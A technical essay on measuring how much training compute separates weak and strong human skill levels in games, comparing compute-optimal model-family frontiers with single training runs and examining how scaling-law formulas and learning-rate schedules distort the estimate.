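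Even the Hex slope, the steepest in the table, is about seven times shallower than the 3,700 points per OOM from Greenblatt's reading of AlphaGo Zero's training run. No one has measured a family slope for full-size Go in this way, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the games.

### Using compute as the measure of skill

Measuring a width doesn't strictly require Elo ratings. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, looked for a measure of skill that would work in games with awkward scoring. In Starpilot, for example, equal gaps in score are not equal gaps in skill. Each destroyed enemy earns 1 point, and reaching the end of the level earns 10 more. An average score of 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but an agent that can do that needs little extra skill to get 15 or 20.

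Their solution is to measure skill in units of compute. A policy is any way of choosing actions in the game. Its intrinsic performance, relative to a given model family, is the least compute that any model in the family, whatever its size, needs to reach the same score on average over seeds.

A human player also has a policy, so people have an intrinsic performance too. For the weaker human level it is the smallest training budget that produces an equally good model, which is exactly the C_bottom of a family width. The same holds at the top. Writing *I* for intrinsic performance, the width is

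$$W_{\text{family}} = \log_{10} I_{\text{top}} - \log_{10} I_{\text{bottom}}$$

In the hypothetical table of beginner, strong amateur and champion, the beginner has an intrinsic performance of 1 unit of compute and the champion 1,000, so the width is 3.0 OOMs. In the special case where the frontier is a straight line, R = s log10 C + a, the width equals the Elo gap divided by the slope s, because a player rated R has log10 I = (R − a)/s and the constant *a* cancels when one player's value is subtracted from the other's.

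This definition works even if the frontier isn't straight, and the scale for average scores doesn't matter as long as better play gets a higher average. Squaring every agent's average score in Starpilot, for example, would change the gaps between agents but not their ranking, so every intrinsic performance would stay the same. However, if a champion beats every model in the family, the definition shows only that the champion's intrinsic performance is higher than the largest budget. Estimating how much higher requires a scale to extrapolate on. The values also depend on the family of models. A better training method lowers them all, and it changes the width if it helps more at one end of the range than at the other.

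Measuring intrinsic performance directly would mean training many sizes with many seeds, much as in the isoFLOP method. Hilton and colleagues economised by fitting a formula to whole learning curves:

$$\frac{1}{I^{r}} = \frac{k_1}{N^{p}} + \frac{k_2}{E^{q}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the network, *E* is the number of game steps it has played, and the other symbols are constants. The first term is large when the network is too small, and the second when it has trained too little. Their program fits the constants together with a rising curve that converts game scores into intrinsic performance, using every point on every learning curve.

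The shortcut has two weaknesses that matter for widths. First, it relies on checkpoints. Hilton and colleagues treat their exponents as uncertain because accurate ones may require a separate run for each budget, with its own learning-rate schedule. Second, the formula fails early in training, so they recommend discarding at least the first 1/64 of each run. In a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, they left out the first 2 billion steps of runs of 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps. Agents pass through beginner level early, so the discarded steps may contain the bottom of the human range.

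### What distorts a family width

An inefficient family doesn't necessarily give a wrong width. If poor settings or badly chosen sizes make every model need twice as much compute as it should, the factor cancels out of the ratio. What matters is the difference in excess compute between the two ends:

$$W_{\text{measured}} = W_{\text{true}} + e_{\text{top}} - e_{\text{bottom}}$$

where *e* is the excess compute, in OOMs, of the best model available at each level. Extra waste at the top makes the width too large, and extra waste at the bottom makes it too small.

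Small errors in network size matter little because skill changes slowly near the peak of the parabola. In Starpilot at 10^18 FLOP, Zheng and colleagues' law gave a network size 31% above the best one. The larger network scored 8 Elo points lower, equivalent to 0.03 OOM of compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a similar tolerance in language models. When they refitted published data from Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method overestimated the best amount of training text by about 60% compared with a fit of the whole loss surface. A model trained with that much text would waste 6.5% of its compute, again about 0.03 OOM.

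A parabola fitted to too few model sizes, or to sizes mostly on one side of the peak, can be wrong. Czech and colleagues showed this with noise-free simulated data. When they centred the tested models on three times the optimal amount of training data at every budget, the estimated optimum was off by a constant factor. When the centre started at the optimum and drifted to three times the optimum at the largest budget, the estimated growth rate of the optimum was also wrong. They see signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

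Their simulations concern the position of the peak, while the width depends on its height. A parabola fitted to one side of a curve can easily get the height wrong too, and if the error is larger at one end of the range, it changes the slope. Training models on both sides of the peak at every budget helps, as does comparing the parabola's height with the rating of the best model in the data.

Settings can cause larger errors. Neumann and Gros kept almost all the default settings of an open-source program to make their results as general as possible. Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), examined Oware and Checkers, where networks above a certain size play worse than smaller ones. Oware agents that they trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the game itself wasn't the limit. The larger Oware networks had become better at judging simple late-game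 positions, which come up very often, but worse at judging openings, which matter more. If the largest networks underperform like this, the frontier flattens too early and the measured width is too large. Settings that suit only large networks have the opposite effect.

Noise is another source of error, because runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different ratings. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained ten copies of each configuration in their league and averaged the middle half of the ratings. If the peak ratings at 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP each had a standard error of 20 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of 14 points per OOM, about 6% of the Starpilot slope, and the width would have the same percentage error.

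Taking an envelope adds a bias because the maximum favours lucky runs. The best of six equally good runs is on average about 1.3 standard deviations better than their mean. If luck has the same effect at every budget, this raises the whole frontier without changing its slope. Neumann and Gros tested for the bias by averaging the six seeds before taking the envelope, and the exponents barely changed. The bias is more of a concern when there are dozens of runs at the bottom of the compute range and only one or two at the top. Beginner level then appears to need less compute than it does, and the measured width is too large.

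Perfect play sets a ceiling on ratings in any game. A straight-line fit that includes agents at the ceiling has too shallow a slope, so Neumann and Gros cut off their size fits where the agents came within ten points of a perfect Connect Four player. Jones's fitted model has a flat section at the top for the same reason. Leaving out the flat part is right for most of the range, but in a game as small as Connect Four, the best people may play almost perfectly, and the straight line then understates the compute needed to match them.

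Some training methods have a performance limit that more compute cannot overcome. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) applied the isoFLOP method to networks that learn by copying an expert's play. In all but one of the Atari games tested, the networks already matched the expert's score, so more compute was unlikely to improve them, leaving nothing to extrapolate. In NetHack, a much harder dungeon game, the fitted curve levels off well below the expert's score. No amount of compute would take that family to expert level, the top of the range, so the range has no finite width when measured with that family. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their Dota 2 family also has a limit, because the ratings of its best agents fell below the trend.

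### The missing human players

Jones, Neumann and Gros, Hilton and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all measured frontiers, but none of them placed a range of human players on one. Calculating a family width requires their slopes and frontiers as well as the positions of a weak and a strong human on the same scale, and those positions are missing for all of these games.

Hilton and colleagues come closest to measuring this width, with two rough comparisons of how quickly people and networks learn. In Starpilot, slowed to three frames a second, a person averages about 20 points after a few games. By their extrapolation, an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to do as well, about 10,000 times as many as the person. In Dota 2, they guess that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match an infinitely wide network trained for 5 billion steps. Each comparison covers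 only one level of skill, but measuring the width of the human range requires two.

Zheng and colleagues' league would be fairly easy to extend to human players. People could play some of the reserved Starpilot levels, and their scores could enter the same table of wins and losses as the agents'. A group of beginners and a group of experts would be enough for a first estimate of the width. Adding people would also give the Elo ratings a direct meaning outside the league, which Zheng and colleagues point out that Elo in a closed league lacks.

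In board games the obvious approach is to let the models play on a public server. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) did this with chess networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. On Lichess, the largest reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was lower. Possible reasons include a different pool of players, small technical problems, and programs exploiting its weaknesses in ways that people don't. Only the rating from games against people is a sensible basis for comparing the network with human levels.

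Family widths are very sensitive to errors in a champion's rating because ratings rise slowly with compute across a family. A 100-point error changes a single-run width by about 0.03 OOM at AlphaGo Zero's slope of 3,700 points per OOM, but it changes a family width by 0.2 OOM at the Hex slope and 0.45 OOM at the Connect Four slope.

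## Why network size makes the two widths differ

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose about seven times as fast per order of magnitude of training compute as the Hex frontier. Go and Hex are different games, but a single training run would probably still improve faster than the frontier if both were measured in Go. A training run keeps the same network from start to finish, and the best size for reaching beginner level is much smaller than the best size for reaching champion level.

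To see what this does to the width, we can compare the compute a run has used when it reaches some level of skill, C_run, with the least compute that any model in the family needs for that level, C\*. The run's excess compute at that level, in OOMs, is

$$e = \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{\text{run}}}{C^{*}}\right)$$

It can't be negative if the family includes the run's own network, because C\* is a minimum. Rearranging gives log10 C_run = log10 C\* + e. Writing this down for the top of the human range and subtracting the same equation for the bottom gives

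$$W_{\text{run}} = W_{\text{family}} + e_{\text{top}} - e_{\text{bottom}}$$

In the hypothetical table of beginner, strong amateur and champion, the large run had 1.7 OOMs of excess compute at beginner level and none at champion level, so its width was 3.0 + 0 − 1.7 = 1.3 OOMs.

The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for curves of any shape. A single run gives too narrow a width exactly when its excess compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is larger at the bottom of the skill range than at the top.

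Extra compute that is large in OOMs can be a small share of a run's total. In the hypothetical table, the large run used 50 units of compute to reach beginner level when 1 would have been enough, but the 49 extra units were only 5% of the 1,000 it used in all. The developer has little reason to avoid this waste, so even a well-planned run can give a misleading width.

### Where a run touches the frontier

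On a plot of skill against the logarithm of compute, no run's learning curve can rise above the frontier. A curve typically touches the frontier near one point, where the run has used the amount of compute for which its network is the right size. Before that point, a smaller network would have reached the same skill with less compute, and after it, a larger one would have.

The gap between the frontier and the learning curve is zero where they touch and positive on either side, so it must shrink before that point and grow after it. The run therefore climbs faster than the frontier before the touching point and more slowly afterwards. At the point itself, the slopes are equal if both curves are smooth. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove this tangency for loss curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They note that the proof can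 fail if the learning rate falls to zero at the end of a run, since the best point may then be the endpoint of the curve.

Experiments show the same pattern. In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) report that small language models are more compute-efficient at first, but larger ones eventually reach a lower loss. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that agents kept improving substantially after passing the frontier, so compute-optimal training stops long before a learning curve levels off. But in a task that Hilton and colleagues built from handwritten digits, the larger networks had still not reached the frontier late in training when the agent was set to look far ahead for the rewards of an action.

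The effect on the width depends on where in the human range the curve touches the frontier. A network that is the right size for the top uses no excess compute there, so the single-run width is too narrow by the whole excess at the bottom. An even larger network uses some excess compute at the top but more at the bottom, so its width is also too narrow. A network too small for the top touches the frontier earlier and uses excess compute by the time it reaches the top. If that excess is larger than the excess at the bottom, its width is too wide.

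A network that grew during training could stay close to the frontier throughout, so its single-run width would be close to the family width. In a simple version of this, Shen and colleagues trained a language model a quarter of the intended size, expanded it fourfold without changing its predictions, and continued training. This took up to 22% less compute than training the large model from scratch. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) instead varied the compute used per example. Its image models divided pictures into coarse patches early in training, which takes less compute, and into finer patches later. In the best case, this achieved the same performance with about 60% less compute. Savings this large suggest that a fixed network uses much of its compute off the frontier.

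It isn't clear whether AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range before or after the touching point. Neumann and Gros calculate that if the trend for Connect Four and Pentago carried over to Go, DeepMind could have done better with the same compute by using a network up to 100 times larger. They see a possible sign of this in the long, nearly flat ends of the published learning curves. If the network was too small, the touching point would come early, and the single-run width could be too large.

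The slope of the three-day run, however, suggests that it had not passed its touching point. A run past that point should climb more slowly than its frontier, but this one was still gaining about 2,000 Elo per OOM after hour 40, four times the slope of the Hex frontier. Both arguments can be right only if Go's frontier is very steep or something else, such as a cut in the learning rate, was pushing the rating up. Neither argument is strong, because each relies on a trend from much smaller games. Neumann and Gros warn that their trend may not apply to Go or to AlphaGo Zero's type of network.

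### Both widths from one formula

A formula for how skill depends on network size and training length lets us calculate both widths. The standard one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, whose authors fitted it to the final losses of more than 400 language models:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The loss *L* measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training examples, which for language models are tokens (short pieces of text). *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data. The size term, A/N^a, is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the data term, B/D^b, is the loss added by limited training.

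Suppose each skill level corresponds to one value of the excess loss, *x* = *L* − *E*, with lower values for stronger players. Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, since every parameter is used to process every example. The constant of proportionality is about 6 for language models. It would be far larger for a program like AlphaGo Zero, which needs 1,600 search simulations to produce one position, but it cancels out of any width if it stays the same throughout.

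To find the frontier, we hold compute fixed and look for the network size with the lowest loss. A larger network reduces the size term but leaves compute for fewer examples, which increases the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the point where the two effects balance:

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

On the frontier, the size term is therefore always the fraction b/(a+b) of the excess loss and the data term the remaining a/(a+b). To divide the excess loss by ten, both terms must fall tenfold, so the network must grow by 1/a OOMs and the number of examples by 1/b OOMs. Compute grows by the sum of the two, which gives the family width:

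$$W_{\text{family}} = \left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}\right)\log_{10}\left(\frac{x_{\text{bottom}}}{x_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

The constants *A* and *B* have dropped out. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, states the same law solved for excess loss, which falls along the frontier as compute to the power −ab/(a+b).

In a single run, *N* is fixed and only the data term can shrink. To reach an excess loss of *x*, it must fall to *x* − A/N^a. Solving B/D^b = *x* − A/N^a for *D* at both ends of the range and taking the ratio gives the single-run width:

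$$W_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{b}\log_{10}\left(\frac{x_{\text{bottom}} - A/N^{a}}{x_{\text{top}} - A/N^{a}}\right)$$

If A/N^a is as large as x_top or larger, the network never reaches the top of the range, however long it trains.

For a very large network the size term is close to zero, and the width becomes

$$W_{\text{run}} \to \frac{1}{b}\log_{10}\left(\frac{x_{\text{bottom}}}{x_{\text{top}}}\right) = \frac{a}{a+b}\,W_{\text{family}}$$

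Across a family, compute grows because both the network and the number of examples grow. A single run uses its full-sized network from the first example, so its compute grows only through the number of examples. The fraction a/(a+b) is the share of the family's growth in compute, counted in OOMs, that comes from more examples. Real learning curves do seem to approach a limit set only by the amount of data seen. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), the curves moved closer to this limit as the models got larger.

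This lets us estimate the limit from published results. If the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.46, the best number of examples grows as compute to the power 0.54, and a very large network gives 54% of the family width. Hilton and colleagues fitted a formula with the same two-term form to intrinsic performance, so the same algebra applies.

| Family | Power of compute by which the best network size grows | Single-run width of a very large network, as a share of the family width |
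|---|---|---|
| Language models (fit of the loss formula) | 0.46 | 54% |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.44 | 56% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.43 | 57% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 0.63 | 37% |
| Dota 2, one against one (Hilton and colleagues) | 0.76 | 24% |

For Craftax, Connect Four and Pentago, these shares assume that the two-term form holds. Hilton and colleagues found that this form closely fits the Starpilot learning curves after an initial period of training. The power for Dota 2 is uncertain because it comes from checkpoints. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give a power of about 0.5 in every domain. The width for a very large network would then always be half the family width.

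None of these shares is small enough to explain the whole sevenfold gap between AlphaGo Zero's slope and the Hex frontier's. A share of 54% would make the run look about twice as steep as the frontier, and a share of 24% about four times as steep. If the formula is roughly right for Go, the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as differences between the games, inflated ratings or the learning rate.

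### A worked example

Let *A* = *B* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 1/3, and let compute be *N* times *D*. Equal exponents are realistic for language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the two are about equal in practice, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a single value for both and got 0.353. Setting *A* and *B* to 1 makes the network sizes arbitrary, so only their ratios are meaningful. Let the weaker human match an excess loss of 0.2 and the stronger one 0.05.

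When the exponents are equal, each term is half of the excess loss on the frontier. At the bottom of the range, both terms are 0.1, which requires a network of 1,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, or 10^6 units of compute. At the top, both are 0.025, which requires 64,000 parameters and 64,000 examples, or 4.1 × 10^9 units. The ratio of the two compute figures is 4,096, so the family width is 3.6 OOMs.

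The table gives the single-run widths for four networks.

| Network size | Compute at the bottom | Compute at the top | Excess at the bottom (OOMs) | Excess at the top (OOMs) | Single-run width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 2.16 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 64,000 (optimal for the top) | 1.2 × 10^7 | 4.1 × 10^9 | 1.08 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15,625 | 3.8 × 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
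| 10,648 | 2.9 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 0.46 | 1.44 | 4.6 |

The 64,000-parameter network provides a check on the identity. Its size term is always 0.025, so its data term must be 0.175 at the bottom of the range. That takes 1/0.175³, or about 187 examples. Training on them takes 64,000 × 187, or about 1.2 × 10^7 units of compute, which is about 12 times the compute for the best model at that level, an excess of 1.077 OOMs. At the top of the range, the network is the best size, so it has no excess. The identity gives a single-run width of 3.612 + 0 − 1.077 = 2.535 OOMs, which matches the result of the single-run formula, 3 × log10(0.175/0.025).

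The network wastes compute at the bottom of the range because it is 64 times as large as the best network for that level, so each example takes 64 times as much compute. It needs fewer examples, 187 instead of 1,000, but that offsets only part of the extra compute. Even an infinitely large network would need 125 examples to reach that level.

A single run overestimates the width only if its network is much too small for the top, with between 8,000 and 15,625 parameters. In that range, the measured width grows without limit as the size approaches 8,000, and networks with 8,000 or fewer parameters never reach the top. At 15,625 parameters, about a quarter of the best size for the top, the excess is the same at both ends, so the width is right. Every larger network underestimates the width, including those between 15,625 and 64,000 parameters, which are still too small for the top.

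In practice, we should expect single-run widths to be too narrow more often than too wide, especially when a run ends far above the best human. A network that is the right size for the end of such a run is too large at every skill level in the human range.

A training run can perform well at the end and still give an inaccurate width. Suppose the developer doubles the network from 64,000 to 128,000 parameters. Reaching the top then takes only 14% more compute, which the developer could easily miss, but the single-run width falls from 2.5 to 2.3 OOMs. Such a small increase in compute for a wrong size near the touching point is realistic. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a language model 2.2 times the best size takes 20% more compute to reach the same loss, with 45% fewer training steps. In the example, a network 2.2 times too large takes 18% more compute and 46%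 fewer examples.

The size of the error also depends on how much of the range we measure. For the network of 64,000 parameters:

| Excess loss at the bottom, with the top at 0.05 | Family width (OOMs) | Single-run width (OOMs) | Single-run width as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 62% |

Near the point where the run touches the frontier, the two have nearly the same slope, so the run gives nearly the right width for a short skill range. As the range gets longer, the run's share of the right width falls towards one half, the limit for a very large network. Adding more beginners to the human range makes the two widths differ more.

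According to the formula, the 70% in the middle row would be the same for any network that is the right size for the top of the range, as long as the excess loss at the bottom is four times as high. Qiu and colleagues explain why. In a compute-optimal run, the size and data terms always end up in the same proportion, so the loss curves of runs of different sizes have the same shape after rescaling. With the exponents used here, a run's excess loss falls to four times its final value after 1/343 of the training.

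They also tested this on transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained to predict either image data or the moves in chess games. Once they divided each run's compute and excess loss by their final values, the loss curves were almost identical. When they let the amount of training grow too fast with network size, the curves no longer matched. These results are evidence for the geometry, though they concern prediction rather than playing strength.

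### What the formula leaves out

The excess-compute identity doesn't depend on the loss formula, but the numbers in the example do. They also depend on a checkpoint being equivalent to a finished model with the same network and number of examples, which may not hold if the learning rate is still high.

The formula is least reliable early in training, which is when a large network passes the bottom of the human range. It implies an infinite loss for a model that has seen no data, but a real untrained network does about as well as random guessing. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a version that levels off at this baseline. In this version, the excess loss is *h*/(1 + *h*) times that of an untrained network, where *h* is the sum of the two terms.

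Suppose the untrained excess loss in the example is 1. A model then has an excess loss of 0.2 when its two terms add up to 0.25, and an excess loss of 0.05 when they add up to 0.053. This raises the family width from 3.6 to 4.1 OOMs and the single-run width of the 64,000-parameter network from 2.5 to 2.7. The standard formula therefore understates both widths, and the gap between them, if the weaker human plays not much better than random.

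Researchers usually leave early training out of their fits. Qiu and colleagues fitted their chess curves only to data after the first tenth of the compute-optimal training length, and even then the fit was worse than on their other data. Hilton and colleagues dropped at least the first 1/64 of each run. The 64,000-parameter network in the example reaches the bottom of the range after 1/343 of its run, well within the part that both groups would have dropped. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a formula for the extra compute a badly sized network needs and, for the same reason, warns against trusting it for very large networks.

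Extrapolating upwards is also unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula predicts language models' loss less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the models in the fit. Since a human range may span several OOMs, a formula fitted at one end could easily be wrong at the other.

The example also assumes that models with the same loss are equally skilled. The shape of the relationship between loss and skill does not affect the widths, as long as it is the same for every network. But if large and small networks with the same loss play at different strengths, the width between two losses is no longer the width between two human players.

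Neumann and Gros found that loss predicted playing strength poorly in Connect Four. They used a perfect solver to label positions from random games, then compared the labels with their trained networks' outputs. Elo rose steadily with network size, but the error in the networks' choice of moves fell only slightly and stayed far from the minimum. The error in their predictions of who would win fell at first and then rose. This may be partly because average loss weights positions by how often they occur, not by how much they matter. Neumann and Gros later found that AlphaZero agents reduce their loss on the most common positions first.

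Replacing loss with intrinsic performance avoids this problem, because intrinsic performance ranks agents by their results in the game. It doesn't solve the other difficulty with games, that the training data change as the agent improves. A language model can learn from the same text whether it is weak or strong, but an agent that learns from its own play sees weak play while it is weak. If a large network improves after fewer games, it also starts learning from better games sooner. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts all examples alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may follow different scaling laws for this reason.

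Their results in Craftax show that even the assumption of a single touching point can be wrong, because the larger of two networks fell behind the smaller one and later overtook it again. They compare this with a known problem, Ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. In that case, a network's excess compute could fall, rise and fall again during training. If the weaker human level lies in the middle of this pattern, knowing that a network is too large for that level isn't enough to tell how much compute it wastes there.

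## When a checkpoint can stand in for a finished model

Even a network of the right size for beginner level usually plays worse partway through a long run than it would if the developer had planned to stop there. The main cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the network's weights.

Each update relies on a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise. Large steps change the weights quickly but keep moving them away from good values, so developers shrink the steps towards the end of a run to let the weights settle. Language-model developers have mostly used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate, which scales the steps, climbs to its peak during a short warm-up. It then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of the peak at the planned end of the run. Halfway through this decline, it is still at 55% of the peak.

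In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) trained language models with cosine learning-rate schedules of different lengths. At each training length, the model whose schedule ended there predicted text better than the checkpoints that longer runs had reached after the same amount of text.

The paper also tests blends of a network's weights from before and after the learning rate fell. The loss dropped smoothly as the blend moved toward the later weights, which suggests that the network was already close to a good solution before the rate fell. Averaging the weights over 500 steps, with the rate still high, gave a good part of the same improvement. Much of the late gain therefore seems to come from removing jitter in the weights, and an earlier checkpoint could have had that gain too.

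### When the effect on the width cancels

The excess compute of a checkpoint has one part that comes from the network's size and another that comes from the schedule. The schedule's part is

$$e_{\text{schedule}} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{\text{checkpoint}}}{C_{\text{finished}}}\right)$$

Both figures are for the same network at the same skill. C_checkpoint is the compute the long run had used when it reached that skill, and C_finished is the compute a run planned to end at that skill would have used.

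Suppose a run's checkpoints gain 1,000 Elo per order of magnitude of compute while the learning rate is high, and lowering it adds 300 points at any level.

| How we read the two ends | Compute at 2,400 Elo | Compute at 3,400 Elo | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from checkpoints before the decay | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 OOM |
| Both from finished models | 50 | 500 | 1.0 OOM |
| Bottom from a checkpoint, top from a finished model | 100 | 500 | 0.7 OOM |

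The mixed reading is too narrow by 0.3 OOM, which is the 300-point bonus divided by the slope of 1,000 points per OOM. The mistake is easy to make because a run that only just reaches the top of the human range does so at its end, after the learning rate has fallen. The opposite mix, a finished model at the bottom and an unfinished checkpoint at the top, would give 1.3 OOMs.

The bonus, like rating errors, matters less on a steep curve. 300 points correspond to 0.08 OOM of training compute at AlphaGo Zero's slope but 0.6 OOM at the Hex frontier's.

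The errors in two readings from before the decay cancel exactly only if the decay bonus is worth the same number of OOMs at both levels. If the curve flattens towards the top, the same bonus is worth more OOMs there, so raw checkpoints make the range look too wide. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate a little with every update, so the later checkpoint is always more decayed than the earlier one. This tends to make the range look too narrow, though hardly at all if both checkpoints come from early in the run.

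### The dispute over the best network size

The same question underlies a well-known disagreement about language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Two years later, in the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best network would be 7.6 times as large and train on only 1.3 times as much text if the power is 0.88, whereas both would grow 3.2 times if it is 0.5. Under the two-term loss formula, a very large network's single-run width would be 12% of the family width with a power of 0.88 and 50% with a power of 0.5.

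Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team over the best network size to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had not fitted the schedule to each training budget, so their results for small budgets came from runs whose learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best network size.

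Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs on networks of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's setup and changed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the power fell as follows:

| Setup | Power of compute by which the best size grows |
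|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for smaller networks | 0.60 |
| Also ending a cosine decay at each budget | 0.57 |
| No decay, but batch size and other settings tuned for each network size | 0.50 |

Matching the decay to the budget moved the power by only 0.03, and the last row reaches Hoffmann's value with a constant learning rate. The decay mattered little because the copied schedule spread it over 131 billion tokens. At these budgets it was never best to train on more than 10 billion, and by then the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Practically every reading came before the rate had fallen much, so the comparison between network sizes was fair.

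The width of the range depends on how good the best models are, as well as on their size. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and that the benefit persisted at larger budgets. The shorter warm-up and the tuned settings mostly helped at small budgets. Omitting those two corrections therefore matters more for the width, because it makes the bottom of the range seem to need more compute than it does, and the range then looks too narrow.

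Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't fully settled what decay does. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, accept that Porian and colleagues could reproduce both earlier results, but point out that Porian's team fitted each law to only 16 training runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the same models before and after decay and reports that the power for the best size rose from 0.574 to 0.686, a larger shift than Porian's and in the opposite direction. Such a shift requires decay to help some network sizes more than others at the same budget. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that larger models do gain more from decay at the same settings. The gain also depends on the amount of training, and tends to be larger with high learning rates and small batches.

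In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the best loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate before and after the decay, so reading both ends before the decay would have given nearly the same family width as reading both after it. The shift in the best size does affect what we'd expect from a single run. By the two-term formula, a very large network's share of the family width would be 43% based on the models before decay and 31% based on the finished ones.

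The frontier's slope is not guaranteed to be the same for undecayed checkpoints and finished models. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes theoretically a training method that uses only the sign of each gradient, and identifies conditions under which a final learning-rate decay makes loss fall faster with compute. Under those conditions, the human skill range would span less compute for finished models than for undecayed ones.

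### Branching short cooldowns from one run

The safest solution is to compare finished models at both ends of the range, and producing them can take less compute than training each from scratch. The developer keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it in a short final phase, the cooldown. Before the cooldown, the learning rate doesn't depend on the run's planned length, so the developer can go back to any saved checkpoint and cool down a copy while the main run continues at the full rate.

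Hägele and colleagues compared this with cosine schedules on a 210-million-parameter language model. A cooldown to zero over the last 20% of steps almost exactly matched the best cosine schedule at different training lengths. Longer cooldowns added little, and in a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps was nearly enough. Lowering the learning rate quickly at first and more slowly later worked better than lowering it linearly.

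They then repeated a small scaling study with both cosine schedules and cooldowns. For each network size, from 33 to 360 million parameters, they needed finished models at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Cosine schedules required three runs from scratch per size, while the cooldown method required one long run and three short cooldowns. The losses were almost identical, and the cooldown method used about half the compute.

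For the Chinchilla models, they estimate that compute would have fallen from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP. Under their assumptions, training one network separately to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter takes 70 units of training. One run to 25, plus 10% cooldowns for the three shorter versions, takes 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5 units. That is 42% as much, the same ratio as in their estimate.

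This method has since spread. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) used it in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* for more than 280 language models with up to 5 billion parameters, partly because they expected checkpoints from cosine schedules to bias their fit. According to the particle-physics guide *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the method requires one or two decay phases per budget. The compute for these phases can add up when a study needs many branches. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, which also varied the learning rate and batch size, the decay runs took about 79% of all compute.

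Measuring a human range should need only a few branches. The developer rates the raw checkpoints to find roughly where the run nears each human level, cools down several checkpoints around those points, and rates the resulting models. A branch that spends the last 20% of its compute on cooldown has to leave the main run at 80 units to end at 100, and the width should be calculated from the 100. All the branches have the same network size, so cooldowns remove only the part of the excess compute that comes from the schedule. Measuring a family width still requires networks of other sizes.

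Cooldowns don't raise every measure of skill equally. When Hägele and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters, scores jumped on some benchmarks but not on others as the cooldown began. In their smaller tests, lowering the learning rate to zero on a cosine schedule improved the loss, but in the larger model it gave a slightly lower average benchmark score than stopping at 10% of the peak rate (45.9 against 46.3). A developer interested in playing strength should therefore measure it by having the branches play games, not infer it from the loss.

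Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints from an old run is a partial substitute for a cooldown and needs no further training. Averaging partway through a cosine schedule brought the loss close to that of shorter, completed runs, but averaging checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate did not match a real cooldown.

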